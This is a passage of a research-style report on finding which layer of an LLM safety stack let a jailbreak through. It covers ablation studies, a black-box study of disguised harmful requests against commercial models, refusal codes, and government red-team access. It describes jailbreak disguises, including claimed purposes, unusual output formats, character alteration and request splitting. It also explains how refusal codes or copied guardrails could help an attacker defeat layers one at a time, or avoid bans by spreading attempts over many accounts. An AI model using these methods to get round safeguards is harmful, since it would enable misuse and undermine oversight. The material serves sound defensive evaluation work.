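These figures count an action as stopped if a layer refers it to a human. When Yang counted referrals as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs that combined a DeepSeek judge with one of the others were worth about 1.3 layers.

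Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but couldn't show that they were independent because none of the four pairings passed the main planned test. The difference between the two kinds of pair was smaller on a set of risky commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of those commands, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

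No attacker was trying to get past these layers. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, then concentrate on fooling the judges.

### Similar safeguards or harder requests?

Both research groups found that safeguards often fail on the same cases, and that differences in difficulty between cases explain a good part of this overlap. Neither group could show that the remaining overlap comes from safeguards working in similar ways. Their results differ on whether the kind of safeguard matters. Yang's judges overlapped much more with each other than with the rules. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's later study, no pair stood out from the undefended runs, not even the two probes, which read the same model and were trained on the same examples.

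Both results could be right, because the experiments differed. Yang recorded each layer's own verdict, while Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded whether the model produced harmful text behind each safeguard. Several of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study also blocked almost nothing under attack. Such safeguards fail together however different they are, so the study had little chance of detecting an advantage from using varied safeguards.

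The two studies also define "difficulty" differently. Yang measures it by how many other layers missed the same action. If those layers are also judges, an action in a blind spot common to all judges looks difficult. When Yang measured difficulty using only the other two judges, it explained 54 percent of the joint misses beyond what independence predicts. Adding the rules reduced this to 32 percent. With referrals counted as misses, the figures were 62 and 48 percent. The share depends so much on the method that Yang declines to settle on one.

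Alotaibi and Ahmed avoid this problem by using the undefended model to measure difficulty. But then a goal can count as easy because of a gap in that model's refusal training, even if a filter would detect the request immediately. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-2, difficulty accounted for 34 percent of the correlation instead of 71 percent, so the difficulty of a request depends partly on the model that receives it.

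If two guards miss the same attacks because they work alike, replacing one with a different kind of safeguard should help. If the requests themselves are hard to recognize, the replacement may miss them too, and improving a layer on those requests would be better. CASCADE's results seem to favor using different kinds of safeguards, since the perplexity filter complemented the classifiers well. But a mixture of easy and hard attacks could produce similar averages.

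### What removing a safeguard can show

If the other layers and the prompts stay the same, the increase in harmful answers after ablating a layer directly measures how many only that layer was preventing. Removing the Jev input filter led to 510 more harmful answers.

Knowing which safeguard failed is less useful when safeguards overlap. Luo and Han tested four guard models as output filters, all together and in every set of three. The four together cut the attack success rate by 87.6 percent.

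| Output guard | Cut when used alone | Cut lost when removed from the four |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 70.8% | 8.6 points |
| GuardReasoner | 67.2% | 3.0 points |
| Llama Guard | 67.0% | 4.4 points |
| XGuard | 15.8% | 0.9 points |

GuardReasoner stopped about two-thirds of the attacks by itself, though a developer who looked only at the ablations might conclude that it did almost nothing. The four losses add up to only 16.9 points because most of the stopped attacks were ones that at least two guards would catch. Removing all four guards because each loss was small would lose the whole 87.6 percent.

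One way to divide the credit is to average each layer's contribution over every order in which a developer could add the layers. Economists call this the Shapley value. In the Jev experiment, the input filter stops 698 prompts if it comes first and adds 510 if it comes second, an average of 604. The model's refusals stop 193 if they come first and add 5 if they come second, an average of 99. The two averages add up to 703, the total that the two layers stopped. This method gives each layer half the credit for the 188 prompts that both would have stopped, which is a convention that another experiment couldn't prove right or wrong.

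A layer can also improve without making the stack safer. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But when the rule layer was combined with any three of the judges, the new rules didn't help the stack catch any more actions, because the judges were already catching the ones the old rules had missed.

#### When safeguards change each other's work

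Some failures occur only when safeguards are combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless prompts with each of their seven safeguards separately, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were answered with every safeguard on its own, so those 23 refusals cannot be attributed to any one safeguard alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so later safeguards receive different input than they did when tested alone.

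Even the order in which safeguards are applied can matter. Luo and Han combined a reminder to behave safely with a set of example refusals, both added to the user's prompt. The reminder alone cut the attack success rate by 18.1 percent, and the examples alone cut it by 12.1 percent. Together, they cut it by 21.9 percent with the reminder applied first and by 30.5 percent with the examples applied first.

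Removing a layer also leaves the others with settings chosen for the full stack. Removing only the output filter from the two-filter Jev system would have raised the share of unsafe-labelled prompts it answered from 5.6 to 6.5 percent. But when Cognetti and Krishnamachari also adjusted the input filter's threshold, the system answered only 4.6 percent and refused the same number of safe prompts as before. They chose that threshold using the same prompts, so the result is probably slightly better than it would be on new ones. Still, removing the output filter without adjusting the threshold would have made that filter look more necessary than it was.

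#### Keeping the attack the same

After removing a safeguard, an experimenter can reuse the old prompts or search for new ones. Reusing them isolates the safeguard's effect on those prompts, but a real attacker would adapt to the change. A new search accounts for that adaptation, but it changes the attack as well as the stack.

On Llama-2, separate searches for attack prompts reached 15 percent of the goals with no safeguard and 50 percent with the safeguard that alters copies of the prompt, so the safeguard appeared to help the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried the prompts found with the safeguard in place on the undefended model. There, 42 percent worked, compared with 53 percent behind the safeguard. Most of the original difference arose because the second search had found better prompts, and the remaining gap was small enough to be chance.

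Filters are easy to remove, but refusal training is not, because it is part of the model. A developer could compare the model with a version that never had the training, but the two might also differ in how well they understand a disguised request.

The most complete experiment sends the same prompts through every on/off combination of the safeguards that can be disabled, which takes 8 runs for three safeguards and 128 for seven. It would reveal overlaps and interactions that removing one safeguard at a time misses, but only for those prompts and one order of the layers. It wouldn't show what would have stopped a jailbreak that got past every layer.

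## Black-box probing of commercial models: the Four-Checkpoint study

In a February 2026 study, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested three commercial models without logs or a way to switch safeguards off. They disguised harmful requests in 13 ways, each meant to get past one kind of safeguard, and inferred from the success rates which kind was weakest. This is the most direct attempt so far to find a failing safeguard from outside the system.

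### Four checkpoints

The study sorts safeguards into four types, which the researchers call checkpoints. A safeguard checks either the request or the response, and it either looks for suspicious wording or considers the text's purpose.

| Checkpoint | What it examines | Attacks meant to get past it | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-literal | Words and characters in the request | Disguise the wording of the request | 3 |
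| Input-intent | The purpose of the request | Claim a legitimate purpose | 4 |
| Output-literal | Words and patterns in the response | Ask for an unusual format and inoffensive wording | 3 |
| Output-intent | Whether the response could enable harm | Ask about detecting, investigating or past cases of the harmful act | 3 |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju assume that the checkpoints form a strict sequence. If a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version, they infer that the disguise got past the checkpoint that stopped the plain request. They base the sequence partly on earlier research that used response times to infer that ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat filtered both requests and responses.

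The Four-Checkpoint study calls its sequence of checkpoints "a useful abstraction rather than a claim about internal architecture." Training affects everything a model does, the study explains, so the model's own tendency to refuse doesn't divide neatly into checkpoints. The study aims to measure which defensive properties hold up best, such as recognizing a harmful purpose behind a respectable excuse.

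On that reading, a developer can use the results to learn which disguises work, whether or not four separate filters exist. But the researchers also recommend strengthening output filtering, and that advice makes sense only if the results reveal something about an actual part of the system.

### The prompts, the models and the judge

The researchers chose 81 harmful requests from four public collections, which held 1,879 in total, many asking for the same thing in different words. They sent 78 of the 81 in 14 versions, one plain and 13 disguised. The other three asked for copyrighted text and were sent only plain and with the three input-literal disguises, because a claimed purpose or an unusual format makes little difference to a request to reproduce a text. This gave 1,104 test cases per model and 3,312 in total, each a single message with no follow-up.

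The study tested the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro available in January 2026 through the companies' APIs, which let programs use a model directly. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Safeguards also differ greatly among recent models. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1 and none with GPT-6 Astra. The Four-Checkpoint results may therefore be a poor guide to current systems.

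Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge. It gave each response one of four grades, and each grade has a weight.

| Grade | Response | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Gives no useful information | 0 |
| Partial leak | Refuses but reveals specific details | 1/3 |
| Majority leak | Gives most of the requested information, with brief warnings or none | 2/3 |
| Full compliance | Answers fully, with extensive harmful detail | 1 |

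Only full compliance counts towards the ASR. The researchers also calculate a weighted attack success rate (WASR), which is the average weight of all responses. Suppose 100 responses consist of 50 refusals, 10 partial leaks, 30 majority leaks and 10 full answers. The ASR is 10 percent and the WASR 33 percent.

### The case for weak output safeguards

The table gives the published results in percent.

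| Requests | GPT-5 ASR | GPT-5 WASR | Claude ASR | Claude WASR | Gemini ASR | Gemini WASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 21 |
| Input-literal attacks | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| Input-intent attacks | 7 | 62 | 3 | 45 | 33 | 72 |
| Output-literal attacks | 61 | 87 | 24 | 51 | 34 | 78 |
| Output-intent attacks | 47 | 82 | 39 | 80 | 33 | 78 |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that safeguards weaken from input to output. Averaged over the three models, the WASR was 13 percent for input-literal attacks, 60 percent for input-intent attacks, and 72 and 79 percent for the two kinds of output attack. They think the models recognize harmful words well but often accept a harmful request that comes with a good excuse, and the output safeguards then fail to catch the result.

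The researchers also found that the models had different weak points. GPT-5 had its highest WASR under output-literal attacks and Claude under output-intent attacks, so they argue that no single repair would suit every system. Claude was the safest model by both measures, followed by GPT-5 and then Gemini.

Across all tests, the ASR was 22.6 percent and the WASR was 52.7 percent. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe the WASR result as 2.3 times the vulnerability measured by the ordinary ASR.

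### What the weighted rate adds

The WASR cannot be lower than the ASR, because it counts full answers as the ASR does and also gives some weight to leaks. How much higher it is depends on the weights, which the researchers spaced evenly. Nothing shows that a majority leak does two-thirds of the harm of a full answer.

The study reports that 41.7 percent of responses were leaks, 28.7 percent were full refusals and 22.6 percent were full compliance, which adds up to only 93 percent. The figure for leaks matches majority leaks alone, and the missing 7 percent are partial leaks, so both kinds together made up nearly 49 percent of responses. The WASR confirms this, since full compliance contributes 22.6 points to it, majority leaks 27.8 and partial leaks 2.3, for a total of 52.7.

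Almost the whole gap between the two rates comes from majority leaks. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe the gap as models refusing in principle but complying in practice, but by their own definitions, only a partial leak involves a refusal. A majority leak is an answer with some of the detail missing. A tester with a looser definition of success would count it as a jailbreak, which would make the ASR 64 percent.

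The choice of measure also changes how much GPT-5's vulnerability seems to vary between attack types. The ASR was almost nine times as high for output-literal attacks as for input-intent attacks (61 versus 7 percent), but the WASR was less than one and a half times as high (87 versus 62 percent).

### Separating the output attack from the excuse

The output attacks also claim a legitimate purpose, as the input-intent attacks do. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge this and say the high success rates reflect both parts of the attack. The obvious way to isolate the effect of the output part is to compare these attacks with those that only claim a purpose.

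Output-literal attacks raise the ASR from 7 to 61 percent on GPT-5 and from 3 to 24 percent on Claude, but only from 33 to 34 percent on Gemini. Output-intent attacks raise it to 47 percent on GPT-5 and 39 percent on Claude, and leave it at 33 percent on Gemini. Because the output attacks added almost nothing on Gemini, its high rates under them seem to come from the excuse.

On paper, the four kinds of attack meet the rank condition described earlier, so a tester could work out how much each one changed its checkpoint's pass rate. But the comparison depends on four assumptions:

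- The claimed purpose is equally convincing in both sets of attacks.
- The output part of the attack affects only the output safeguard, and not how an input filter or the model treats the request.
- Both versions ask for equally harmful information.
- The judge grades both by the same standard.

There are reasons to doubt all of them, starting with the claimed purpose. The input-intent attacks use four excuses: research, fiction, forensics and prevention. The published example of an output-literal attack is presented as security work, which is closest to prevention. Prevention was the most effective excuse on GPT-5 and Claude and the second most effective on Gemini, so it is a fairer comparison than the average of all four. For single techniques, the study gives only the WASR.

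| WASR | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four excuses | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Prevention only | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| Output-literal attacks | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output-intent attacks | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Compared with prevention alone, output-literal attacks did better on GPT-5 but worse on Claude and slightly worse on Gemini. Output-intent attacks still did better on GPT-5 and Claude.

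The output-literal attacks probably had side effects too. On Claude, the three formats had WASRs of 24, 54 and 74 percent, although all three included instructions to avoid harmful wording. The least successful format did worse than any of the four excuses did alone. Getting past an output filter can't make an attack less successful, so either that format changed how Claude treated the request or its accompanying excuse was unusually weak.

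### The missing refusals

The grades provide another way to check whether GPT-5's ASR rose from 7 to 61 percent because the output-literal attacks got past a filter that replaces harmful responses with refusals. If so, the filter must have blocked at least 54 of every 100 responses to the input-intent attacks, and the judge would have graded those as refusals.

GPT-5 refused at most about 11 percent of the input-intent attacks. With so few full answers, a higher refusal rate would have kept its WASR below 62 percent. The same kind of calculation gives ranges for the other models' refusal rates. For output-literal attacks, the study itself reports the refusal rates.

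| Model | ASR, input-intent attacks | ASR, output-literal attacks | Refusals, input-intent attacks | Refusals, output-literal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 61% | At most 11% | 0% |
| Claude | 3% | 24% | 14–24% | 33% |
| Gemini | 33% | 34% | At most 9% | 0% |

Claude refused more of the output-literal attacks than of the input-intent ones, even though its ASR was eight times as high on the output-literal attacks. On both GPT-5 and Claude, ASR rose mostly because incomplete answers became complete. Few refusals turned into answers, though one would expect that change if the attacks had defeated a blocking filter.

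An output safeguard that cuts responses off or makes the model try again could produce incomplete answers instead, so it remains a possible explanation.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, when training GPT-5, replaced an approach that taught models either to comply or to refuse. Each response to a safety-related prompt earned a reward equal to its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. An unsafe response therefore earned nothing, however helpful it was, and a safe one earned more if it was useful. For requests that could be either legitimate or harmful, the model learned to give general information without the details that would make it dangerous. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate.

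A model trained this way should give many incomplete answers and few full ones when a harmful request comes with a legitimate-sounding reason. GPT-5's ASR of 7 percent and WASR of 62 percent are consistent with this. The judge may have graded permitted overviews as majority leaks. If so, no safeguard failed, and an unusual format might have drawn more detail from the model without involving any filter.

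I doubt this accounts for all of GPT-5's majority leaks, since that grade is for responses that give most of the requested information. Someone would have to compare the responses with OpenAI's policy to find out how many broke it.

### Disguises that did worse than plain requests

Two of the three input-literal attacks, one that alters characters and one that splits the request into pieces, had a lower WASR than plain requests on every model. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju take this as a sign of robust safeguards. They suggest that models now recognize these disguises and treat them as suspicious.

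GPT-5's WASR fell only slightly, from 7.4 percent to 7.0 with one disguise and 6.6 with the other. With 81 prompts, moving one response by one grade changes the WASR by 0.4 points, so these drops are equivalent to one and two such changes. Claude's WASR fell by the equivalent of five and seven one-grade changes. The drop was substantial only for Gemini, from 21.4 percent to about 15.

Even a clear drop doesn't show that an input filter worked. As in the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the model may have recognized the disguise or failed to understand it, and the system may have no separate input filter. In the one reply the study quotes, Claude refuses after remarking that the user is breaking the request into parts. This reads like the model's own refusal rather than a filter's standard message.

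These attacks also couldn't have revealed a weak input filter if the model refused most of what the filter let through. Suppose a filter passes half of all plain requests and the model fully answers 4 percent of those it receives, so the ASR is 2 percent. A disguise that completely defeats the filter without affecting the model raises the ASR only to 4 percent. The measured ASR on GPT-5 and Claude rose from 2 to 3 percent, so the filter could have failed badly without anyone noticing. The low rates are good evidence that the whole system resists these disguises, but they don't show which part is responsible.

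### Whether the attacks asked for the same thing

Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak test as a comparison between a plain harmful request and a disguised version sent to the same system. If the disguised version asks for something less harmful, the system may answer it more often even if no safeguard has failed. This is a particular problem for output-intent attacks, which replace a question about committing a harmful act with one about detecting or investigating it.

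Dhahbi and Thimmaraju argue that the harmful information is still there, because a detailed explanation of how to detect an attack has to explain how the attack works. This is plausible for hacking and some kinds of fraud, but less so for hate speech, the largest category with 19 of the 81 prompts. The harm in hate speech often lies in the text itself, so explaining how moderators recognize hateful posts is not the same as writing one.

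The judge was poorly placed to detect the difference because it received only the category of harm and the response. The researchers withheld the original request so that its wording wouldn't bias the judge, but without it the judge could not determine whether a response gave "most requested information."

In one of the study's examples, the judge graded a reply as full compliance even though the published excerpt doesn't contain the requested article. Claude refused the plain request for a fake news article about a political candidate. It answered the output-literal version with a reply organized as a procedure for detecting misinformation campaigns, including a list of common manipulation methods. The judge's reason for the grade was that a reader could reverse-engineer those methods. A judge asked whether Claude had written the article would probably have said no.

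*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) proposes a stricter test that would classify many of these responses differently. A language model sees only the response and reconstructs the request that the response would answer. The response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction matches the original request better than it matches most of a set of similar decoys. A request about preventing harm counts as different from one about causing it, even when the topic is the same. The test is designed to err towards missing successful jailbreaks, so its rates would probably be too low. But grading the same responses both ways would show how much of the output-intent result depends on the change of question.

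#### A judge that was also a contestant

Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own responses and those of its two competitors, and rated itself the safest. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge this conflict of interest and try to limit it with detailed grading instructions and a manual check. The judge agreed with human grades on 91 of 100 responses. They had also tried Claude Haiku 3.5 as the judge, but it often underestimated leaks when responses included educational disclaimers.

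They give only one agreement figure for all 100 responses, so readers can't tell whether the judge was easier on Claude or harder on certain formats. Favoritism towards Claude would affect the models' ranking, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-5's ASR rose so much from one kind of attack to another. A tendency to grade structured, technical-looking responses as more complete could explain at least part of that rise.

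The judge also had to name a checkpoint for each response. These labels can't serve as ground truth, because the judge had no more access to the inside of the system than the researchers did.

### Was there an output filter to get past?

No record confirms that any of the three systems had all four checkpoints. There is some evidence that Gemini lacked an important one. According to Google's developer guide *Safety settings*, the API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers its cloud service, gives the same default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward.

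Both pages could have changed since the tests. In November 2025, two months earlier, Google listed the default for newer stable models as "Block none," but another sentence on the same page still described a default that blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. Some protections, such as those for child safety, are always on.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju say they used consistent parameters but don't report any safety settings. If they kept the defaults, Gemini may have had no general output filter to get past, which would explain why adding an output attack hardly changed its ASR. The 78 percent WASR would then be a reason for the developer to switch a filter on rather than evidence that the filter needed repair.

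Output filters can be very effective. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Its task was unusually easy because it only had to search each response for a short list of known secrets, and a filter for harmful advice has no such list. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that output filters are weak because of their position, a bias that some suspiciousness scores also have.

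### How stable the grades were

The main experiment sent each version of a prompt only once. To see how much the grades varied between runs, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model ten times each, using 8 of the 81 prompts.

| Difference between highest and lowest grade | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9% |
| One grade | 43.0% |
| Two grades | 5.2% |
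| Three grades | 2.9% |

The researchers count the first two rows as stable, which gives 91.9 percent, and conclude that a single run is reliable. That is reasonable for the average WASR, where small changes in both directions tend to cancel out. The 91.9 percent figure is much less reassuring for the ASR, which counts a majority leak as a failed attack and full compliance, only one grade away, as a successful one.

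More than half of the combinations changed grade during ten runs. The published summary doesn't show how many of them changed to full compliance. Eight of the nine combinations that ranged from full refusal to full compliance involved input-intent or output-literal attacks, the two kinds whose comparison matters most here. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju overstate this evidence when they describe safety mechanisms as deterministic.

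Random variation is unlikely to explain GPT-5's rise from 7 to 61 percent, but it could easily explain the one-point difference between Gemini's results.

### Testing the method on a known stack

The quickest check would be to send the same prompts to an open model with no filters. If the output attacks still had the highest success rates, high rates on a commercial system would not be evidence of a weak output filter. If the output attacks did no better than the excuses alone, the researchers' interpretation would look much stronger.

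A full validation needs a stack with four known filters, one for each checkpoint, around a model whose refusals the experimenters can also record. They should log what happens to every prompt, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did. They should also run each filter on requests and responses that another layer has already blocked, so that masking doesn't hide its result. One team would build several versions of the stack, each with a different filter weakened or missing. Another team would run the attacks, see only the final responses and name the faulty filter. Guessing among the four filters would be right a quarter of the time.

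The prompts would also need to separate the parts of an attack. They should use each excuse alone, each output format alone, and every pairing of the two, while the underlying request stays the same. The judge should see that request and should not be one of the tested models.

The team running the attacks should state in advance what pattern of results each fault would produce. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) did this for known defenses in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They identified the condition each defense relied on, derived the pattern that would follow if an attack violated it, and looked for that pattern in tests on six openly available models. The Four-Checkpoint study has no comparable prediction for a missing filter, so its results can't distinguish a system without an output filter from one whose output filter always fails.

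Predictions about which defense will stop an attack can be wrong even when the defenses are known. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared a system with no defenses to versions with only refusals, only usage limits, or all defenses. The experimenters expected each defense to stop only its own kinds of attack. The usage limits stopped all 10 cases of excessive consumption, but they also stopped all 9 disclosures of sensitive information. An outsider who matched defenses to threats by purpose would have credited the wrong defense with stopping the disclosures.

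Dhahbi and Thimmaraju posted the Four-Checkpoint study as a preprint on February 10, 2026, and it has only one version. A search in December 2026 found no replication and no published reply. The researchers have released their data and code, so others could regrade the responses with a judge that sees the original requests. Others could also run the responses through a known output filter such as Llama Guard, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju propose. That would show how many of the harmful answers that filter would have caught, but not whether the companies had their own filter that missed them.

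## What extra access reveals, from refusal codes to internal states

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju had to infer everything from the text of the responses. Some testers have more to work with, such as a code returned with each response, a version of the system with some safeguards switched off, or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text.

### Codes and scores that come with a response

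A company that offers a model through an API can return more than the model's text, such as a code for why a response ended or the scores from its filters. Suppose the API for a three-layer stack returns one of these four codes.

| Code | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocked | The input filter blocked the request | What the model and the output filter would have done |
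| Model refused | The input filter passed the request and the model refused it | Whether the output filter would have blocked an answer |
| Response blocked | The input filter and the model let the request through, and the output filter blocked the result | Whether the blocked text was really harmful |
| Completed | Every layer let the exchange through | Whether the answer was harmful, and which layer should have stopped it |

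A successful jailbreak gets the same "completed" code as an answered harmless request, so codes, like a log of the first safeguard to block each request, help only with failed attacks. The code for a model's refusal may also be hard to provide. A refusal is ordinary text, so unless the company adds a step to recognize it, it would be coded "completed" too.

The codes are more useful for comparing versions of one request. Suppose a plain request returns "prompt blocked," a disguised version returns "response blocked," and a further rewording succeeds. The disguise got past the input filter and the model, and the rewording got past the output filter. The model may have written a milder answer to the rewording, so the tester should repeat the disguised and reworded requests and read the answers.

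In the Four-Checkpoint study, such codes would have shown how often an output filter blocked GPT-5's responses, which readers now have to infer from the grades.

Refusal codes show how far each failed attack got, but the first layer to block an attack hides how later layers would have responded. The codes can't show which layer was designed to stop an attack, or which repair would have stopped a successful one.

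Filter scores can help the tester choose a repair if the API returns them even when nothing is blocked. Suppose the output filter blocks any response that scores 0.80 or more, and a jailbreak's response scored 0.74, while the input filter gave the prompt only 0.05. Lowering the output filter's threshold to 0.70 would have stopped this attack, but no usable threshold for the input filter would have. The tester would still need scores from legitimate requests to know how many more of their responses the lower threshold would block. This comparison covers only the filters, because refusal training has no threshold to adjust.

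Without codes or scores, a tester can still use a refusal's wording and response time to infer where it came from, though the wording often doesn't show this. A very fast refusal suggests that the model never ran, but a model that refuses in one short sentence can be nearly as fast as a filter. Repeating the request averages out random network delays but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

### Signals that help attackers too

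AI products usually reveal little about their safety mechanisms, but Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Peering Behind the Shield* that an outsider can sometimes recognize a known open-source guardrail inside a product. A tester could then run a separate copy of the guardrail on a jailbreak and the product's answer to see how it judges each. An attacker could also use a copy to prepare attacks, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that attacks designed for a particular guardrail work better than those made without knowing which guardrail is in use.

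Refusal codes create the same conflict. Suppose each of three independent layers passes one in ten rewordings of a request. An attacker who sees only success or failure needs about 1,000 tries on average to get past all three. With codes, the attacker could work on one layer at a time and might need only about 30 tries, if the changes that get past one layer can be kept while the rest of the request is reworded. Real attacks can rarely be split into such separate steps, but the advantage could still be large.

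One way out is to give detailed signals only to testers the company has vetted.

### What government testers received

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testers' access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of tests on Claude by the same institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Those tests concentrated on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks.

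| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Early versions of the classifiers |
| Reduced protection | Models without certain guardrails, and selected safeguards switched off | Versions ranging from no protection to full safeguards |
| A view inside a safeguard | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | Live classifier scores |
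| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard architecture, known weaknesses and detailed content policy |

With this access, testers can in principle answer "which safeguard failed" in all three of its meanings. They can switch off safeguards to find out which ones an attack gets past. They can compare a safeguard's behavior with the policy it is supposed to enforce. They can also ask the company to change one part, then try the attack again.

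A monitor's reasoning can further narrow the choice of repair. If the monitor failed to notice that a request was dangerous, it may need more training. If it noticed the danger but concluded that the policy allowed the request, the policy or the monitor's instructions may be at fault. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its verdict, so the tester should confirm the explanation by changing something and running the attack again.

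#### What the companies repaired

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in OpenAI's policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers.

OpenAI also corrected settings that had let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. The filters had never checked that content, so they had not misclassified it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's system had a similar gap, a rule that let some responses skip the output filter. Testing each filter separately would miss such gaps, and OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful.

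Anthropic patched early classifiers that were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make a model behave in ways its designer didn't intend. It also improved its detection of harmful requests written in code. After one universal jailbreak, it rearranged its safeguards instead of patching the specific weakness. A fault-localization method that ranks existing parts could not have suggested this repair, because the repair changed how the parts were arranged.

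Another case shows why more than one safeguard may be responsible for a failure. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, the full attack worked about half the time. Blocking any one step might have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day but didn't say in its account which step it blocked.

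#### Safeguards that watch the account

For UK AISI's tests, OpenAI switched off the system that bans accounts for misuse. By the end of the most intensive period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full moderation system, and their attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI expects a real attacker would have been noticed and eventually banned.

A three-layer model leaves out account bans, which respond to a user's history rather than to a single request. Switching bans off was sensible because a ban would have ended the tests. But a jailbreak found with bans off shows only that the other safeguards failed. With bans on, an attacker might have been banned before finding it, or might have avoided a ban by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

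#### How much the public can check

UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The findings are in the companies' own accounts, and neither company published a pass rate for any layer. Those accounts are good evidence that testers with inside help can find faults in particular components, but they don't show how often the testers identified the wrong component.

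Other evaluators have had coarser access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organizations testing for cybersecurity and biological risks used models with and without safety mitigations to measure what the models could do. Comparing the two versions shows the combined effect of the removed safeguards, but not how much each contributed.

Evaluators may also have difficulty publishing more detailed results. OpenAI's published contract terms require evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A version with one safeguard removed would normally be an unreleased model, so an evaluator could know exactly which layer let an attack through but need permission to publish the evidence.

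### Evaluators working inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture that includes testing model safeguards.

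An evaluator with an employee's access could probably test one filter at a time, but the company decides what access to grant. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of access, which let assessors get saved versions of a model, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what an evaluation needs. Some assessors can therefore examine individual components. METR had already helped stress-test a monitor and had provisionally agreed to assess monitoring again.

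But the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, not on customer-facing safeguards. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Solving these problems wouldn't show which filter let a user's jailbreak through.

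The access may also be narrower than OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but Mowshowitz argues that the program doesn't provide it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed.

### Finding the failure inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine why its refusal training failed on a particular jailbreak. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a series of internal layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. (These layers are parts of one model, not separate safeguards.)

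Some patterns in the activations correspond to recognizable concepts, such as harmful requests or computer code. Researchers find many of these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection of concepts.

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) use these concepts to compare a jailbreak with the plain request behind it, which the model refuses. Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the jailbreak too.

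#### How LOCA chooses a change

The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first pairs up their tokens, repeating or skipping some of the plain request's tokens where necessary. It then measures how differently the model would begin its two replies. If p(t) is the probability that the reply to the plain request starts with token t, and q(t) is the same probability for the jailbreak, the difference is:

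D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t))

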